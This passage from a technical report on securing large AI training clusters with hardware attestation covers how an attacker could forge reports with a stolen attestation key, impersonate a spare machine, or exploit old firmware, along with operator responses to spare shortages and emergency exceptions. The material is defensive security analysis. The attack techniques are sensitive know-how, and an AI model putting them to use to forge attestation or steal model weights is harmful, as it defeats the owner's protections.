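Manufacturers offer similar but narrower mechanisms. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements also let an owner sign a machine's identifier, but only for Intel processors. AMD's alternative signing key, whose certificates can omit the chip identifier, shows which cloud provider runs the machine but not whether the machine is on the owner's list.

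### Reusing a stolen attestation key

A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than relayed evidence because it lets the attacker write the report. The attacker can include the verifier's nonce, an approved measurement and their own public key. The report is false but its signature is valid, and the usual tests for freshness and key ownership don't expose it.

The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the chip it came from, so the verifier can still use the list of approved processors to reject keys from machines the owner never enrolled. A key from an enrolled machine passes this check, so the verifier should also allow only one active session for each hardware identity.

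| What the attacker has | Does the list of approved processors stop it? | Does the one-session rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine machine that the owner never enrolled | Yes | Not needed |
| A key stolen from such a machine | Yes | Not needed |
| A key stolen from a machine now in the run | No | Yes, while that machine is connected |
| A key stolen from a waiting spare | No | No, if the attacker switches off the spare first |
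| An enrolled machine with tampered memory | No | No |

A key stolen from a waiting spare is the hardest to detect. When a spare restarts normally, the verifier loses contact with it and then receives a report with the same chip identifier and a new public key. An attacker who switches off the real spare and uses the stolen key elsewhere produces the same sequence. The attacker still needs acceptable GPU evidence, but could relay it from the spare's own GPUs if they still have access to them.

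Some restarts should therefore require a person's approval. A restart the owner scheduled, such as one after a firmware update, needs little attention. If a spare restarts for no known reason and a machine in the run fails soon afterwards, the promotion service could choose a different spare and leave the first for inspection. When two sessions present the same identity, the service should suspend both, because it can't determine which is genuine. Suspending a working machine would stop the job, so an attacker with one stolen key could also use this rule to interrupt training.

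If the owner discovers that a processor's attestation key was stolen, removing the processor from the list blocks it sooner than waiting for the manufacturer to revoke its certificate. Firmware updates limit the harm from thefts that nobody discovers. Attestation keys change with each security update, according to Sakurai, so a key stolen before the update should stop working once the policy requires the newer version.

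This protection fails if the thief has the secret from which a processor derives all its keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that extracted this secret from AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. Anyone with the secret should be able to sign a report for firmware that the machine doesn't run. The attack doesn't require opening the server, so it may leave no trace in a custody record. Excluding that generation would be the safest response for a sensitive run.

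### Offering old firmware that the policy still accepts

Machines in storage don't get updates, so a spare may start with firmware that has a known flaw. The verifier receives a genuine report with an old version number and accepts it if the policy's minimum version is too low.

Fabricked is one example of the possible damage. It gives a malicious host full read and write access to a protected virtual machine without physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) appears to describe the fix, since it concerns the same kind of flaw. It lists the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept for each server series:

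- 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, which also needs a particular mitigation flag
- 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series
- 5 for the newer 9005 series

Each series has its own sequence of numbers, so the policy needs a separate minimum for each. A single minimum of 5 would admit vulnerable machines from all the older series.

Deciding when to raise the minimum firmware version is harder. AMD released the server firmware in November and December 2025 but published the advisory on 14 April 2026. For about four months, an owner who waited for advisories had no public reason to refuse the older versions. Raising the minimum soon after each firmware release would shorten this period, but spares without the update would become unusable. Neither approach helps with a flaw AMD doesn't know about.

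### Evidence of physical identity or location

An attacker can steal keys and forge reports, as described above, because software can copy a digital identity. Physical properties are harder to copy, so a verifier could use them as additional evidence that an enrolled machine is still the same one and in the right place.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different memory locations. They use the pattern of small differences in these times as a fingerprint. One GPU's pattern hardly changed during six hours under full load, and a classifier distinguished it from a second GPU's pattern with 100% accuracy.

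The test compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, so it doesn't show whether the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research for the claim that such GPUs can be distinguished. A training cluster needs that ability because thousands of its GPUs may be the same model. Nobody appears to have tested the method in confidential mode.

The verifier also receives the fingerprint as data. It checks a summary of the measurements against its hashes without needing access to the GPU, so an attacker who has recorded an enrolled GPU's pattern might be able to submit the recording. Attested software could take the measurements accurately, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can falsely claim to run that software.

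For location, the same paper uses the time that a message takes to travel to the machine and back. If the shortest round trip from a known point is t, the machine can be no farther away than

r = ½ × t × v

where v is the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about two thirds of the speed of light. A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds gives a limit of 79 km. With 168 measuring points around the world, Alpay and Alpay located one rented GPU to within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations. An earlier test with 30 points was much less precise and couldn't exclude Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia.

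A host can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster, so a short round trip is good evidence that something nearby answered. However, the nearby device may be a relay that forwards the request to a distant machine. Alpay and Alpay rely on the GPU fingerprint to detect a relay, which brings back the problem of copied measurements.

Location measurements are also too imprecise to detect most threats to a spare. With an error of 44 km, they can't distinguish the machine room from a repair shop in the same city. Measuring to within 100 metres would require timing accurate to about one microsecond, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that. Even a perfectly accurate location wouldn't rule out tampering by maintenance staff who work in the right building.

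Location evidence is most useful against an attacker who presents a machine in another region or country. An unexpected fingerprint or location is a good reason to hold back a spare, but a machine that matches should still have to pass attestation and be on the owner's list of approved hardware.

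## What should an operator do when no attested spare is ready?

When a machine fails and no attested spare is ready, the operator can wait, restart the job on the same hardware, or run it with fewer machines. The operator can also ask the model's owner to admit a machine that doesn't meet the policy. The right choice depends on what caused the shortage and how long it will last.

### How shortages arise

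Several machines may fail before the operator can refill the pool of attested spares. If another healthy machine is free, the shortage lasts as long as that machine takes to start and attest, usually minutes. If every candidate needs repair, the shortage can last days.

A switch fault can cut off far more machines than the pool can replace (32 in ByteDance's recovery tests), but it doesn't damage them. Their confidential virtual machines keep running and keep their keys, so they can rejoin the run when the network recovers. Because some links and switches recover by themselves, ByteDance's system typically tolerates two alerts within five minutes before it evicts machines over a network problem (Wan and colleagues). An attested run has more reason to wait, since it has to admit an evicted machine again.

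A verifier outage prevents new machines from attesting, and a revoked firmware version can disqualify the whole pool at once.

### What a ten-minute shortage costs

Suppose a job runs on 98,304 GPUs in 12 replicas, as in Meta's test, and a shortage delays a replacement by ten minutes. The job loses 16,384 GPU-hours if all the GPUs wait, but 1,365 if eleven replicas continue. Lao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 GPUs at $1.44 million a day, based on Amazon's public prices. At that rate, the shortage costs about $61,000 in a full stall and $5,000 with eleven replicas running. One such shortage a day would lower effective training time by 0.69 percentage points in a full stall and 0.06 with eleven replicas running.

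The table leaves out the ordinary recovery time, which the job would lose even with a spare ready.

| Response | Training time lost to a ten-minute shortage | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 minutes | Nothing |
| Restart on the same hardware | None, if the restart works | A machine that still works |
| Continue with 11 of 12 replicas | Equivalent to 50 seconds | A job built from replicas |
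| Rearrange the job over the remaining machines | At least 3 to 4.5 minutes, estimated for 32 GPUs | Suitable software and spare GPU memory |
| Admit a machine by exception | The time needed to approve and start it | Giving up a condition of the policy |

### Restarting on the same hardware

Some failures stop a training process without disabling the machine. Kim and colleagues give the example of a contained memory error, which can end the process but leave the GPU usable without a reset. A brief network fault can also leave processes hung on working machines. When no spare is ready, it makes sense to retry a machine that passes its tests, even if the operator would normally replace it.

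Their system, Leto, prepares for such failures. It keeps the model state in a separate process, so the state survives if the training process crashes. A second training process waits on the same GPUs to take over. On clusters of up to 72 A100 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based alternatives. Both extra processes could run inside one confidential virtual machine, but nobody appears to have tested this. The A100 predates NVIDIA's confidential mode, which requires an H100 or later.

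Whether the machine must attest again depends on what survived:

| What happened | What survives | What the machine needs before it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The training process crashed or hung | The virtual machine, its keys and its certificate | A valid certificate and new connections |
| The network failed and came back | The same | The same, plus a new key pair and a place on the membership list if the run evicted it |
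| Kubernetes replaced the pod, but not the virtual machine | The virtual machine, but not the pod's private key | New evidence and a new certificate |
| A GPU needed a reset | At most the virtual machine, without the GPU's session keys | New GPU evidence |
| The virtual machine or server restarted | Nothing in memory | Full attestation and new keys |
| Someone replaced a part | Nothing in memory | Enrolment, then full attestation |

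After a simple process crash, repeating the attestation would reveal little, because the measurement would still be the one from launch.

In C8s, recovery software should restart a process inside its existing pod rather than replace the pod, especially if the verifier is down. By default, C8s gives each pod its own confidential virtual machine, so a replacement pod has to start and attest from the beginning. C8s can also run one confidential virtual machine for the whole server, but each new pod still needs its own certificate (Asad and colleagues).

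ByteDance already restarts jobs without sending them back through the scheduler when engineers change the training code. In Wan and colleagues' tests on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, jobs resumed within 46 to 65 seconds this way, compared with 454 to 768 seconds through the scheduler. In an attested run, the owner would also have to approve the new code before the restart.

### Continuing with fewer machines

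In Meta's test, each GPU ran at about 450 teraflops with either twelve or eleven replicas, so the job lost only the missing replica's share of the work (Salpekar and colleagues). More and smaller replicas would reduce that share, but each replica has to hold a complete copy of the model state. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas, so losing one reduces throughput by 5% to 10%.

A ten-minute absence lasts about 30 training steps. The 256-GPU experiments found no lasting effect on accuracy with up to three replicas absent at once, for as long as 4,000 steps, or about 22 hours at the large job's speed. Training did fluctuate more, and to reduce this the paper recommends multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still running. With eleven of twelve running, that lowers the rate by about 4%.

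If one replica is absent much more than the others, its absence will also leave it with unused data when they finish. Meta requires the job to train on every batch exactly once, so a returning replica resumes its own data where it stopped.

This design also limits the damage from a switch fault. Meta places all the GPUs of a replica in the same building or network zone, so a fault in one rack's switch will probably stop only one replica, however many machines it disconnects. Separate failures are worse, because four failed machines in four different replicas would stop a third of the job.

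In that case, the operator could dismantle one of the four stopped replicas and use its healthy machines to repair the other three, so that eleven replicas run instead of eight. The borrowed machines have already attested and may still hold valid certificates, so this could work during a verifier outage. Each machine would still need a promotion check and a new place on the membership list. If the owner limits each machine to the keys for one stage of the model, the operator can choose a machine that already worked on the stage it will take over. Salpekar and colleagues don't describe this method, and moving machines between buildings could slow communication.

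A job without replicas can redistribute its work across the remaining machines. Lao and colleagues tested two systems that do this, Oobleck and Parcae, on a 6.7-billion-parameter model using 32 GPUs. Removing a machine took 57 seconds in Oobleck and 21 in Parcae. Adding one took over 100 seconds in Oobleck and over 200 in Parcae, while starting the whole job in Megatron-LM took about 100 seconds.

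If the 32 GPUs are in four machines, losing one machine reduces throughput by at least a quarter. Over a ten-minute shortage, removing the machine, running at three quarters of normal speed and then adding a replacement would lose about five minutes of training in Oobleck and six in Parcae. Waiting for the replacement and then restarting would lose nearly twelve minutes, so rearranging is worthwhile for this small model if the shortage lasts ten minutes.

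It is much less promising for large ones. Both systems ran out of memory on a 39-billion-parameter model. Neither can split the optimiser state among ranks, a technique large jobs often use. When the set of machines changed every ten minutes, Oobleck made almost no progress on a 20-billion-parameter model in two of the three configurations tested and ran out of memory in the third.

Rearranging also complicates key release. A machine limited to one stage's checkpoint key may receive layers from another stage and need that stage's key too. Over several shortages, some machines could collect the keys to much of the model.

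### When the verifier or key broker is down

A verifier outage doesn't have to stop a run, because C8s certificates work until they expire. A spare that attested before the outage can still replace a failed machine if the promotion service is working and the surviving machines can send the model state to the spare. The operator should therefore run the promotion service separately from the verifier, so that one fault doesn't disable both.

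The certificate lifetime determines how long the run can continue. Working machines have to renew early, because a synchronous job stops when the first certificate expires. If 1,024 machines had 12-hour certificates with evenly spread expiry times and renewed only at the last moment, an outage would stop the job within 42 seconds. If each machine renews halfway through its certificate's lifetime, every machine always has at least half of that lifetime left:

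| Certificate lifetime | Outage the run can always survive | Longest time a revoked machine can stay | Renewals an hour for 1,024 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2,048 |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 341 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 171 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 85 |

Doubling the lifetime doubles both the outage that the run can survive and the time that a revoked machine can stay in the run. The promotion service can remove a machine sooner by issuing a new membership list without it. However, an untrustworthy operator controls the network and could block the new list from reaching the other machines. Expiry needs no message, so the lifetime still limits how long a revoked machine can stay, provided the machines have a trustworthy clock.

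Giving spares 15-minute certificates keeps their attestation results recent, but a 15-minute outage would then disqualify the whole pool. Certificates that last several hours are better if the promotion service also checks the policy version.

If one of the verifier's two replicas fails, Asad and colleagues have a new replica attest to the surviving one and receive the signing key, encrypted so that only the new replica can read it. If both fail, every machine needs a new certificate. Checking 1,024 machines one at a time would take between 20 minutes and 19 hours, at the earlier estimate of 1.2 to 66 seconds each. The two replicas should therefore not share a switch or power supply.

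### When the policy disqualifies every spare

Suppose every machine in the run has the same firmware and a six-hour certificate, and the owner raises the minimum firmware version at 10:00. The promotion service immediately rejects the spares. The working machines continue, but their renewals fail, and the first certificates expire at about 13:00, which stops the whole job if it is synchronous. At 1.23 replacements a day, there is a 14% chance that the job will need a spare before 13:00 and have none.

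Raising the minimum thus amounts to scheduling a shutdown unless the operator can update the machines in time. The owner should decide explicitly what happens to working members, and the answer depends on the flaw:

- If the operator can exploit it without physical access, as with Fabricked, the job should stop at once. The weights may already have leaked, but stopping protects later progress and any data the machines haven't yet read.
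- If it requires physical access and the machines are in a guarded building, the owner can set a deadline for the update and let the run continue until then.

The same deadline can apply to spares. If 1,023 working machines have the flaw, refusing a spare that has it too protects little. An idle spare is still the riskier machine, but also the easiest to update. The operator should update the spares first, half at a time so that the pool never empties. The policy can then require the new version for every promotion.

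Updating the working machines is slower. Assume that updating and attesting a group of machines takes 30 minutes, and that each planned swap pauses the job for 20 seconds, about what TrainMover achieved on 1,024 GPUs. An ordinary restart across the 1,024 machines, which have 8,192 GPUs, takes about 6.5 minutes.

| Method | Time to finish | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the job and update every machine at once | 37 minutes | 37 minutes |
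| Swap machines in groups, using 4 spares | 5.3 days | 85 minutes |
| Swap machines in groups, using 61 spares | 8.5 hours | 6 minutes |

With only four spares, stopping the whole job is faster and wastes less GPU time. Swapping machines in groups is better with a large pool, but it takes 8.5 hours and the certificates last only six, so the verifier would have to renew them under the old rule until the deadline.

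### Emergency exceptions

The argument for admitting a machine by exception is that idle GPUs are expensive. At Lao and colleagues' price, ten idle minutes on 16,000 GPUs cost $10,000, and an eight-hour overnight shortage costs $480,000. Someone responsible for the budget could reasonably ask why one outdated machine should keep the other 1,023 idle.

But the weights cost far more to produce. At the same price, a run as long as Llama 3's 54 days would cost about $78 million. If theft would cost the owner that much, an exception that saves ten minutes is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 1 in 7,800 chance of theft. For the eight-hour shortage, the threshold is about 1 in 160. The real loss could be much smaller or larger, and nobody can estimate the chance precisely, so these figures show only that a short stall can't justify much risk.

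The owner also can't partly admit a machine. To train, the machine must read the parameters of its layers unencrypted. The owner can limit it to one stage of the model, but evicting it later doesn't recover what it has already read. Its gradients can also damage the model by corrupting the update on every other machine. The owner can undo that damage by returning to a checkpoint saved before the exception, so the job should keep one.

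An untrustworthy operator can create a shortage of attested spares, for example by switching them off. If the policy relaxed automatically whenever the pool was empty, the operator could get an exception at will, so only the model's owner should be able to grant one.

A narrower exception could accept an older firmware version under these conditions:

- The newer version fixes only flaws that require physical access, and the machine has stayed in a guarded room.
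- The exception names particular processors and GPUs, and every other condition still applies.
- It ends after a few hours, and no certificate issued under it lasts longer.
- Several people at the owner's organisation sign it, and none of them works for the operator.
- It goes into a log that the operator can't change.

C8s shows only the current and previous lists of accepted measurements, so an exception would no longer be visible after two later changes. The owner would have to keep a complete history separately, because Asad and colleagues leave that to future work.

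Even with these limits, the machine would fail the test for a safe replacement unless the owner would accept the same firmware on any machine in the run. In that case, an ordinary policy change with a deadline is simpler. The exception is also unlikely to help much. Collecting several signatures could take longer than a ten-minute shortage lasts, and in a shortage of several hours the operator may have time to update the firmware.

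If the operator has to skip a step to save time, it is better to skip a long hardware test than attestation. An attested machine admitted without the test may crash or corrupt the training, but the job can recover from either by going back to an earlier checkpoint.
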